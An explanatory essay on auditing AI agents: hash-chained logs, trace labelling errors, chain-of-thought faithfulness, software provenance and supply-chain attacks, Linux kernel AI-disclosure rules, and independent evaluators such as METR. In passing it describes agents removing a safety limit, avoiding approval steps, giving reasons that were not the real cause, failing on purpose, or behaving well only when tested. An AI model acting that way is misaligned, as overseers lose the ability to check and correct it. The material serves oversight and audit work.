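Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence about current systems. They first scanned six prominent open-source agent projects with a tool that analyses code without running it. It reported 617 security findings. Of these, 269 were critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept a model's input without checking it. The findings are security weaknesses, not gaps in logging. The researchers argue that projects with such weaknesses are unlikely to keep trustworthy records, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The count may also be too high. When a later version of the tool scanned another project, OpenClaw, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions.

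Checking and recording an agent's tool calls before they run can add little delay. Aegis, a program that sits between a model and its tools, allows, blocks or holds each call for a person to review, and records the decision before the call runs. Across 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the component that made each call, but often not the chain of delegation behind it.

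Finally, the researchers tested a method for estimating which agent wrote which part of a text when the log is gone. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes, which somebody with the right key can later detect. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that stripped out all agent identifiers, accuracy fell to 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the harsher result is impressive only if the test required more than naming the right agent. The method also works only if somebody installed it in advance, and it can't recover an approval that left no trace in the text.

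All three tools come from the same research group, which has not yet fully audited a working system. The speed result is the most useful of the three because it removes a common excuse for not keeping records.

### A log that shows when someone has changed it

A record is weak evidence if somebody can quietly edit it. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and it is practically impossible to find a second text with the same code. In a hash-chained log, the code for each entry depends on its content and on the previous code:

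$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here is a log with three entries. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agent asks to delete 2,400 users | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager approves 24 deletions | b05a |
| 3 | Agent deletes 2,400 users | 42d9 |

Suppose someone later changes "24" to "2,400" in the second entry. Anyone who recalculates its code will get something other than b05a, so they will know the entry has changed, but not what it said before. A forger could also recalculate the second and third codes, which would make the log look consistent again. But the last code would no longer be 42d9, so an auditor who had kept a copy of it elsewhere would notice. Without an outside copy, a forger with full access can rewrite the whole chain, or remove the last entry and leave a valid chain of two.

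Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log after the fact can't show that nobody edited it before it was signed. For example, a signature added on Friday can't rule out edits made on Thursday.

The chain protects only the entries written to it. If the agent also deleted 500 users through a database console that isn't connected to the logger, the three entries remain consistent. If the deletion tool wrongly reports 24 deletions after making 2,400, the chain preserves the wrong number.

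Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, sets out what each mechanism can support, what it assumes and what it leaves open. Part of the model looks like this:

| Mechanism | What it supports | What it assumes | What it does not establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash | The stored record matches the earlier code | The record is still available in a fixed format | That the record is true or complete |
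| Copy of the code held elsewhere | The record existed by a certain time | The outside service is reliable | Exactly when the event happened |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Only its owner can use the key | That the signer was honest or had authority |
| Approval record | Somebody approved a particular action | We can check the person's role and authority separately | That the person understood the consequences |
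| Logger | The event passed through the logger | Nothing can silently bypass it | That the logger captured every event |

The model is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested it on a working system. Its practical use is to make auditors state which property each piece of evidence supports, since "the log is verified" could refer to the property in any of the five rows.

For completeness, Brömme suggests comparing the log with a list of events that should be there:

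$$C = \frac{M}{N_{\text{expected}}}$$

$M$ is the number of expected events that the log contains. If the server's scheduler started the deletion job on all 30 nights of November and the log has 29 of those runs, $C$ is 29/30, or about 0.97, and one night needs explaining. The expected number has to come from a source other than the log, because otherwise the missing night would be left out of both numbers and $C$ would be 1. Even with a separate source, the comparison can't reveal an event that nobody expected.

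An auditor may be unable to answer a question even with an intact and complete log. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, asks whether a human could have intervened. A log might show that a deletion ran at two in the morning without showing whether anyone with the authority to stop it had a warning and enough time to act. In another example, one agent reads confidential documents about a business deal and a second writes to the company's traders. Each action is allowed, and there is a violation only if information passed from the first agent to the second, so the log has to record that link. A log without it can satisfy a legal duty to keep records without showing whether a violation occurred. Janssen plans to test this by giving expert panels different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results.

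### Who keeps the record, and what it leaves out

An agent's own report of its work is useful, but the agent may be wrong about what it did. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness, the ordinary program that assembles the model's prompts and runs its tool calls, record the work in a store that the agent can't change. Keeping the log separate matters even if the agent never tries to hide anything. When a task goes wrong, the harness may restore the agent's files and conversation to an earlier state, which would erase the failed attempt from a log kept among them. Auditors often want to see that attempt.

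Brömme assigns the recording to a different part of the organisation from the one that runs the agents. Shah and Kathrotia's design doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the stored records, so an auditor who doubts the company also needs codes or copies that the company doesn't control. Using an AI agent as the auditor raises the same problem. Brömme recommends giving it its own keys and its own access to the records, and having people check a sample of its findings, but concedes that this may only move the problem of trust from the agents to their auditor.

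Most current traces list prompts and tool calls, but Shah and Kathrotia argue that the cause of a failure often lies between them. For example, when a conversation becomes too long for a model, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. In one benchmark they cite, such summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's restrictions. If a user says "never touch the backups" and the summary omits this, a list of tool calls will show the agent overwriting the backups for no apparent reason. A record of the summary would show that the agent no longer had the instruction.

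They built a recorder that covers these steps as well as memory, delegation and restoration, and tested it on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone detected 16.7% of the faults. A standard tracing format detected 23.3% and raised false alarms on 35% of the fault-free runs. The full records detected 98.3% with no false alarms. The researchers designed both the faults and the records, so the recorder would probably detect a smaller share of faults that nobody had anticipated. They also note that an agent might act through a channel the harness doesn't log.

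### Errors in the labels on traces

Few people read traces in full. Programs usually reduce them to labels such as "correct" or "verified", which people then count. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested how well such labels describe what happened. The researchers gave eight models arithmetic word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong answer 15% of the time. They did not tell the models about the errors, but they had a record of every true and false value.

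In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The model used 6 instead, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and reached the right answer. The program that checked for verification recorded none because it counted only repeated calls. In cases where the researchers could tell what happened to a wrong value, the share that was silently corrected ranged from 10% for one model to 85% for another. A company that read only the program's labels would wrongly conclude that these models had accepted the calculator's errors and reached the right answers by chance.

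The program also applied the label "verified" to traces that did not deserve it. One of the researchers reviewed 81 traces for which this label could be compared and agreed with the program on 67 (83%), but a program that never marked anything as verified would have matched the reviewer on 75. The published counts imply that the program marked 16 traces as verified and that the reviewer agreed on only four of them. In the other 12, the model had only repeated a call, often because it was stuck in a loop.

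Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and here it was 0.29. Two people who labelled a random sample of traces without seeing the automatic labels also had a kappa of 0.29 with each other. People disagree about what counts as checking too, so a badly written program is not the only difficulty.

In a second task, the models answered chemistry questions using values from a database, some of them wrong. The models couldn't work out these values themselves, and when the database gave a wrong one, they used it in 681 of the 702 cases where the outcome was clear. Three of the models had often rechecked the calculator in the arithmetic task, but they stopped doing so here. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent that appears careful on easy work will also be careful on work that nobody can check in their head.

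The labels came from the researchers' own software, so other programs may do better or worse. But the study supports keeping the part of the trace that each label is based on, and allowing the answer "can't tell". Using a language model to assign the labels reintroduces the bias that affects AI reviewers. In Nag and colleagues' comparison of five models, Claude Sonnet 5 scored all the traces, including its own, and came first with 95.1 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5 with 80.6. It may have deserved the higher score, but the design can't rule out favouritism.

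### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace can include this text, known as a chain of thought. The text often reads like an explanation, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts it as one only if the conclusion depends on the written steps and the text discloses every important cause of the conclusion.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons explain its choice by changing the prompt and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes asking the small model Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and cited its popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.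 The show's position had affected the choice far more than its popularity, but the model's reasoning had not mentioned position.

This example was selected and comes from a small model, but similar omissions are common. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint in the prompt disclosed this less than 20% of the time. Asking the model afterwards doesn't seem to help much. Karvonen and colleagues gave other models two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour, but this did not help them predict how the Qwen models would respond to a changed prompt.

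Other experiments show that written reasoning can control what an agent does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to decide which log files to move, some of which were locked. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. That file's lock then changed once before the decision, so the agent had to keep track of it. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 4 pairs when it was locked at the time of the decision and in 37 when it was unlocked. When the researchers swapped the reasoning within each pair, the model moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked file in 4, following the reasoning even when it contradicted the prompt. In a second model, the swap had a much smaller effect in the same direction, changing the counts from 7 and 12 to 12 and 7.

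These results are compatible. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Written reasoning helps a model keep track of which files are locked, for example, but the model can pick a show from a list without it. An auditor can therefore give more weight to the steps of a long calculation than to a stated motive, although an agent that needs to write out a calculation may still omit its reason for doing it.

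A good reason for an action may not be its cause. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on traces, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that influenced it. For example, the agent that removed the deletion limit from the function explained that the database already had one. An auditor could confirm this by looking at the database, but the agent might have removed the limit anyway, perhaps because a test was failing. To find out, the auditor could run the agent several times on a copy of the system without the database's limit. If the agent still removes the function's limit, the stated reason did not cause the decision. Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations, which ran 5 to 15 experiments of this general kind, cost about $1 to $2 each.

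An agent's written reasoning is most useful to an auditor as a source of leads. If the agent writes that it intends to avoid an approval step, somebody should investigate at once. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the agent had no such intention.

### What the records cost

Text records take little storage space. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand of them takes about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day take about half a terabyte. Storing the full text of prompts and results takes more space, and storing what an agent sees when it works by looking at a screen takes far more, because a thousand screenshots can take gigabytes. The company may also have to keep some records for a long time. If an agent saves something to its permanent memory, an auditor can trace a later mistake back to its origin only while the original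 conversation still exists.

Privacy is harder to deal with. Suppose a former member asks the company to erase their data. The agent deletes the account, but the trace of that deletion contains the member's name and email address. Removing the entry would break a hash chain. Shah and Kathrotia's design avoids this by keeping codes in the log and the sensitive text in a separate, protected store. The company could then erase the text and leave the chain intact, although a later auditor would learn only that a record had existed. An ordinary hash of an email address is not private, because anyone can hash a list of known addresses and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents anyone without the key from doing this.

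Traces may also contain trade secrets, security details or another company's data. Nag and colleagues note that some commercial systems expose only part of what happened during a run, which rules out several of the paper's checks. Brömme doesn't resolve how an outside auditor could verify selected records without seeing the confidential material around them. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and encryption, but haven't established which methods would preserve enough detail for an audit.

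People's time is probably the most limited resource. At ten seconds per record, reading a run with a thousand records takes nearly three hours, and *Research with AI Agents* (2026) observes that stored reasoning is usually too long for people to review. Programs can't yet take over all of this reading. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures in groups of agents, on which the best of the first three methods tested found the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. A company can make better use of its reviewers by having them read every blocked call, approval and exception, and a random sample of the other records.

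## Records of where a contribution came from

A trace usually stays with the company that ran the agent, so people who receive the code have to rely on a provenance record instead. *Tracks*, a page of the SLSA standard for protecting software on its way to users, describes levels of completeness and trustworthiness for such records. For agent-written code, people may also want to know which model wrote it, but there is much less agreement on how to record that.

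### One change from request to release

Suppose the membership company asks an agent to add the thirty-day renewal period to its deletion function. The company also sells the program to sports clubs, which install it as a package. A provenance record could collect the following on the way:

| Stage | What the record could contain | Who can vouch for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The task, the standing instructions, the employee who set it | The company |
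| Writing | Model and version, tools, files the agent read | The harness that ran the agent |
| Testing | Which tests ran, on which version of the code, with what results | The test server |
| Review | The human approver and the exact version approved | The site that hosts the code |
| Build | The source code, the build steps, the other packages used | The build platform |
| Release | A hash of the finished package, and a signature | The build platform or the publisher |

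Anyone with the source code can check the entries for a reproducible build by repeating it and comparing the results. The writing stage is much harder to repeat, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time and its provider may have withdrawn the version used. The clubs therefore have to trust whoever ran the agent for that stage.

The entries also have to refer to the same version of the code. If the agent makes one more edit after the approval, the record can correctly list an approval and a build even though nobody approved the code that the clubs receive. Storing a hash of the code with each entry would reveal this, because the two hashes would differ.

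### Signatures and attestations

A digital signature lets a reader check who vouches for a record. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Software uses the private key to compute a signature $\sigma$ for a record $m$, and a reader uses the public key to check it:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, \sigma) = \text{accept}$$

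If someone changes even one character of $m$, the check fails, and making a valid signature for the changed text is practically impossible without the private key. The reader also has to know whose public key it is. A certificate signed by a service the reader trusts can link the key to a person, a company or a particular build process.

An attestation is a signed statement about a contribution. It identifies the contribution by its hash, so nobody can attach it to a different file. SLSA's build records use the format of in-toto, an open standard for attestations. A simplified one for the clubs' package might look like this, with an invented name and shortened hashes:

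```
subject:  members-4.2, hash 9f3a
type:     build provenance
source:   the company's repository, version 51c0
process:  the release workflow
builder:  a hosted build platform
```

With in-toto, a project can also check the whole route from writing to release. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and the keys that may sign for each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. The verifier checks the signatures against the plan, and checks that nothing changed between steps:

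$$H(\text{output of step } i) = H(\text{input of step } i+1)$$

If somebody alters the code between review and build, the hashes differ. If the reviewer approved bad code, they all match.

### What the SLSA levels promise

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. The page SLSA's *Build* defines four levels, which differ in how hard it is to forge a build record:

| Level | What it requires | What it promises |
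| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A provenance record for the package | Helps catch mistakes, such as building from code that isn't in the project's repository, but is trivial to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build; forgery takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| L3 | A platform that also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Protects against tampering during the build; forgery is beyond most attackers |

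From L2 upwards, the build platform signs the record, rather than the developer. A club that installs the package should check that the signature is valid, that the package's hash matches the one in the record, and that the builder and repository are the ones it expected. The last check is easy to skip. An impostor can publish a package under a similar name with a valid record of the impostor's own repository, and a club that checks only the signature will accept it.

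Few clubs could check every package that their software uses, so SLSA allows a verifier to do the checks and publish a signed summary. This saves a lot of work, but clubs must also trust the verifier.

Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a Source Track to cover how source code was produced, which the build levels don't address. It provides evidence about each commit (a saved change to the code), including whether the project enforced its review requirements and which identities were involved.

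If an agent works through an employee's account, the record of its contributions will list only the employee. Giving the agent its own account and key would distinguish its work from the employee's and let the company withdraw the agent's access without locking the employee out. The record also needs to include the model's version, because the company may switch the agent to a new model and keep the same account.

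### Harmful software from trusted accounts

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had done useful work on the project for more than two years and had become a maintainer. Jia Tan signed the releases containing the backdoor with a genuine key, so the signatures were valid.

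Part of the harmful code was in the release files but not in the public repository. If users had accepted only files that a hosted platform had built from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put that part in the repository too, where other people would have been more likely to notice it. If nobody had noticed, the release would have had valid provenance and still contained the harmful code.

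Attackers can also use a trusted account to do harm without its owner's knowledge. Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. In a later attack of this kind, 32 harmful packages came through one compromised account and one build process, according to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

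Unit 42 dates the first harmful npm packages with valid SLSA provenance to May 2026. On 11 May, attackers ran their own code inside the genuine release process of TanStack, a family of web development libraries, and published 84 harmful files across 42 packages. The attack, a worm, then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from other organisations. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the provenance records accurately listed the repository, release process and build platform that the packages came from. A user who compared all three with the expected values would have found nothing wrong.

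Several news reports said that these packages had L3 provenance. SLSA replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, and that a platform with the isolation L3 requires would have prevented this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the standard already included the isolation requirements. SLSA also says that isolation doesn't help if the source code itself is harmful. Moving from L2 to L3 means that users trust the platform instead of every developer who can influence the build. On GitHub, reaching L3 currently requires a shared build procedure, so users also have to trust whoever controls it.

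Other evidence could have exposed the attack sooner. TanStack's tests had detected a problem, and both runs that published harmful packages failed, but the packages had already been published. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. An independent party could also have rebuilt the packages from the same source on its own machines. If the builds were reproducible, a difference between the rebuilt and published packages would have pointed to tampering.

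### Labels for AI-written code

The simplest way to record AI authorship is to add a line to the commit message. In its 2026 guidance, the Linux kernel project asked contributors to add an `Assisted-by` line with the AI tool's name and the model version.

In July the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) proposed a patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, which shortened the line to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Brauner argued that naming the model gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in a reply by Mauro Carvalho Chehab, pointed out that some developers may be using unreleased models whose names are not public.

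The shorter label still didn't show how a contributor had used AI, which is what a reviewer most needs to know. David Hildenbrand, a kernel maintainer, wrote that he couldn't tell this from the label, and that without the label he couldn't tell whether a contributor had used AI at all. In the discussion of a later version of the patch, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding a few words such as "design, codegen, tests", and reported that it was easy to teach an agent to do this.

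The bigger problem was that few people used the label. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that about 10% of the changes for version 7.3 (1,884 of 18,533) carried it. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. It seems clear that many people had left the label out, even though the first figure counts changes and the second counts contributors. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that some had never heard of the rule and others deliberately ignored it. At least one maintainer removed the labels before applying patches.

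On 8 October the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the requirement, and the current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer mentions the label. But it forbids AI agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The line is plain text, not a digital signature. A human must add it, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

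The kernel's *Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still ask contributors to disclose which tools they used, which parts of the work the tools affected and how they tested the result. Contributors should include their prompts if a few of them produced most of the code, and summarise them for longer sessions. Maintainers may ask for more tests or a fuller explanation, or reject the work.

The maintainers suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. This gives reviewers what they need, but the cover letter is not normally part of the code's permanent history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a personal blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether they came from AI-written code. The old label could rarely have settled this either, because so few changes carried it.

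### When contributors do not disclose

If few people use a label, its absence is almost no evidence of human authorship. Suppose that half of the 18,533 kernel changes involved AI and that all the labels were truthful. Then about 7,382 of the 16,649 unlabelled changes, or 44%, also involved AI. Seeing no label would lower our estimate of the chance that a change involved AI only from 50% to 44%.

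Labels can also be false, even signed ones. A company can reduce this problem by having its harness record the model automatically, but an open-source project that accepts patches from strangers can't, because each contributor controls the computer that runs the agent. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, argued in January that documentation would never solve the problem of careless AI contributions, since the people who send them don't label them.

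If a contributor doesn't disclose AI use, maintainers can look for signs of it in the code or the message. But one developer wrote on the kernel mailing list that even many such signs aren't definite proof, and that a contributor can simply deny having used AI. The developer thought this had probably already happened in one part of the kernel. A hidden signal like the one Nian and colleagues tested would be better evidence, if the contributor's model adds one and later editing hasn't destroyed it.

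Even a fairly accurate detector would misclassify many patches. If it flagged 80% of AI-assisted patches and 5% of the others, then among 1,000 patches, half of them AI-assisted, it would miss 100 and wrongly flag 25. Many patches mix human and AI work, so the detector would also need a rule for how much AI counts. And a detector that recognises AI-written code in general can't identify which model wrote it, which is the information needed to find the rest of that model's work.

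### Finding everything a faulty agent made

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for recording which model was used. The project could find the commits that might be affected if a court ruling on copyright went against a particular model, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet couldn't guess whether either use would prove valuable.

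Manufacturers use batch numbers in a similar way to recall faulty products. Suppose the membership company discovers that one model version tends to treat missing dates as zero. That version wrote 300 of the 12,000 changes the company has accepted this year, and 40 of those 300 deal with dates. Reviewers can read these 40 first, then the other 260. Without a record of which model version wrote each change, they would have to search all 12,000.

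Such a search works only if the records are reasonably complete. If half of the kernel changes involved AI, as in the example above, a search for the label would find only about a fifth of them. The shortened label wouldn't help to find one particular model's work. Other models may have made the same mistake, and other agents may have copied the faulty code into their own work. The company should therefore also search for the mistake itself, and use the records of what each agent read to find possible copies.

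After the discovery of the xz backdoor, developers reviewed Jia Tan's other contributions, and the developers of libarchive, another compression library, undid a change the account had made in 2021. They could find these contributions because the account had used the same name throughout. Someone who contributes under several names is much harder to trace.

Provenance records can also help attribute faults by showing which model wrote a change and who approved it. A company could use them to compare fault rates between models, but it would need to allow for differences in the difficulty of their tasks. If staff give the hardest work to the best model, that model may have the highest fault rate.

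### Authentic evidence and claims about behaviour

Knowing where something came from doesn't establish what it does. Bousetouane (2026) argues in *EIO-Agents* that provenance also doesn't establish what a piece of evidence means for a claim about an agent's behaviour. Suppose the company's test server had signed its report of zero failures on the day it searched the wrong folder. The report would be true and the clubs could verify its origin, but they could still lose their lifetime members.

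Bousetouane proposes rules for which evidence can support which claims. To show that an agent obeyed a harmful instruction hidden in a document, for example, an evaluator must cite both the document and something the agent did, such as a tool call. The document alone shows only that the instruction existed. Agreement among AI judges that the agent probably obeyed can't replace a missing record of the action. Under these rules, AI judgements alone can send a release to human review but can't automatically block it.

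The rules define 110 combinations of evidence type and source type. Only 11 of these can show by themselves what an agent did, and three more count only if the evaluator also cites the matching tool call. A claim that meets the rules gets the status "proven", but Bousetouane notes that it can still be false because a check or a record may be wrong.

Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai and the University of Chicago, and hopes the rules will become a common standard. They would require an evaluator to explain why a signed test result supports a conclusion, which the signature alone doesn't show. But they cover 58 predefined kinds of behaviour, so someone still has to notice when the behaviour that matters, such as deleting a lapsed member's settings too early, is not among them.

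## Outside evaluators and the grounds for trusting them

A signed test report can show that the results came from a company's server, but the company chose which tests to run and which results to publish, and it wants its product to pass. Its statement that the product is safe is therefore weaker evidence than the same statement from someone with nothing to gain.

Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much less a report of low risk should count when it comes from a system's maker than when it comes from an outside evaluator. Suppose we think there is a 60% chance that the system's risk is low. If the risk is low, the maker will say so 95% of the time. If the risk is high, the maker will still report low risk 60% of the time, because its staff want to release the system and share the same blind spots. An outside evaluator will report low risk 90% of the time when the risk is low and 20%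 of the time when it is high. With these invented figures, a report of low risk raises our confidence that the risk is low to 70% if it comes from the maker and to 87% if it comes from the evaluator. The evaluator's report counts for more because the evaluator is more likely to notice a high risk and report it.

### What an evaluator needs

To do this, an evaluator needs competence, access to the evidence, independence and freedom to publish. The work of METR, whose study of project maintainers appeared earlier, illustrates all four.

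In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised the sample size and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An evaluator without experience with such surveys might have accepted the survey result.

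Outside evaluators' access has grown quickly. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) read unredacted drafts, asked follow-up questions, and received further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as employee-like access, meant to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

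Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether they are free to publish is a separate question. For a review that METR published on 20 October, Anthropic had the right to redact any part or veto the whole thing. It did neither, but readers can't know whether a harsher review would have been published. The terms were better for an assessment that METR published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

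### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for audits of this kind. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The two tasks are separate because a developer's claims can be true while its practices fall short. For example, a company might truthfully claim that it reviews 1% of its agents' sessions, and the auditor might still find that 1% is too little.

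The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions, because a sound judgement of one part can be a poor guide to the rest. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
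| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Company-wide risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
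| AAL-4 | Enough to detect deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might interview staff and inspect a model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power and records of the company's decisions. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. Using such a summary would add the AI system to the audit's trusted base.

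Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of them no longer holds. For example, a favourable finding about the program that monitors a company's agents would lapse if the company replaced that program. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to gain from more auditing, though this doesn't make the levels less useful.

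### Grading an auditor's independence

The assurance levels concern how much an auditor sees and takes on trust. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade the auditor's independence, which matters more as companies start to use AI agents as auditors. An audit gets a grade from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

- **Control and payment ($P$).** A party that reviews itself gets 0, and another team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation that the audited party pays gets 2. The top grade requires someone else to appoint and pay the auditor, who must also have an enforceable right of access.
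- **Shared systems ($S$).** An AI auditor that runs on the same model as the agent gets 0. A check that uses no trained model, such as a person redoing the work, gets 3. In between, the grade depends on what the two share, including training data, tools and hosting.
- **Evidence ($E$).** The agent's own account gets 0, and logs that the agent's provider could alter get 1. Records get 2 if an outside witness would reveal any later change, and 3 if protected hardware also prevents anyone from fabricating them in the first place.

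The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

$$g = \min(P, S, E)$$

Suppose the membership company's agent has to let annual members renew within thirty days. It counts the thirty days from their last payment, when it should count from the expiry date. By the time a membership expires, those thirty days are long over, so the function deletes lapsed members at once. The company's audit team asks a second agent, built on the same model, to review the change. It reads "within thirty days" the same way and approves. The company could improve the audit in steps:

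| Audit | $P$ | $S$ | $E$ | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's audit team uses the same model and the provider's logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An outside firm, paid by the company, does the same | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A person at the firm redoes the important checks | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The tools also sign each call, and an outside witness protects the log | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Hiring the outside firm doesn't help at first, because its AI auditor still misreads the sentence.

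Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the cost of sharing a model with a method from reliability engineering, which puts the earlier calculation of shared blind spots into a formula. Let $\gamma$ be the chance that a shared cause makes both the agent and the auditor miss a fault, and $q$ the chance that each misses it independently when there is no shared cause. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q^2$$

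Suppose the agent and the auditor each miss 300 of 1,000 faults, and 90% of each one's misses have a shared cause. Then $\gamma = 0.27$ and $q \approx 0.041$, so both miss the same 271 faults, and the auditor catches only 29 of the 300 that the agent missed. An auditor that missed as many faults, but independently of the agent, would catch 210.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume the 90% figure for an auditor from the same model family. Using this figure and an assumed 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, they calculate that a conventional internal audit would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. Sion and April's experiment with a fresh copy of the builder's model suggests that real audits may do much better.

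Taking the lowest grade stops a company from hiding bad evidence behind a reputable firm. But it gives an outside audit with a shared model the same 0 as a company's review of itself, so readers should look at all three grades. The grades also don't cover completeness. A provider of verification tools found 74 web addresses in its own register where its software had stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signed hash of what the software read would be genuine but would not cover the rest of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. They also warn of "well-attested irrelevance", where a badly designed audit gets a high grade.

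### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in the previous report. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do serious harm covertly, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

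Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

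Evidence of limited capability is easier to find than evidence of good intentions. A model that repeatedly fails at a task probably can't do it, unless it is failing on purpose, but a model that behaves well in a test may have recognised that it was being tested. METR (2026) raised this problem in March about an earlier report, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of the August report.

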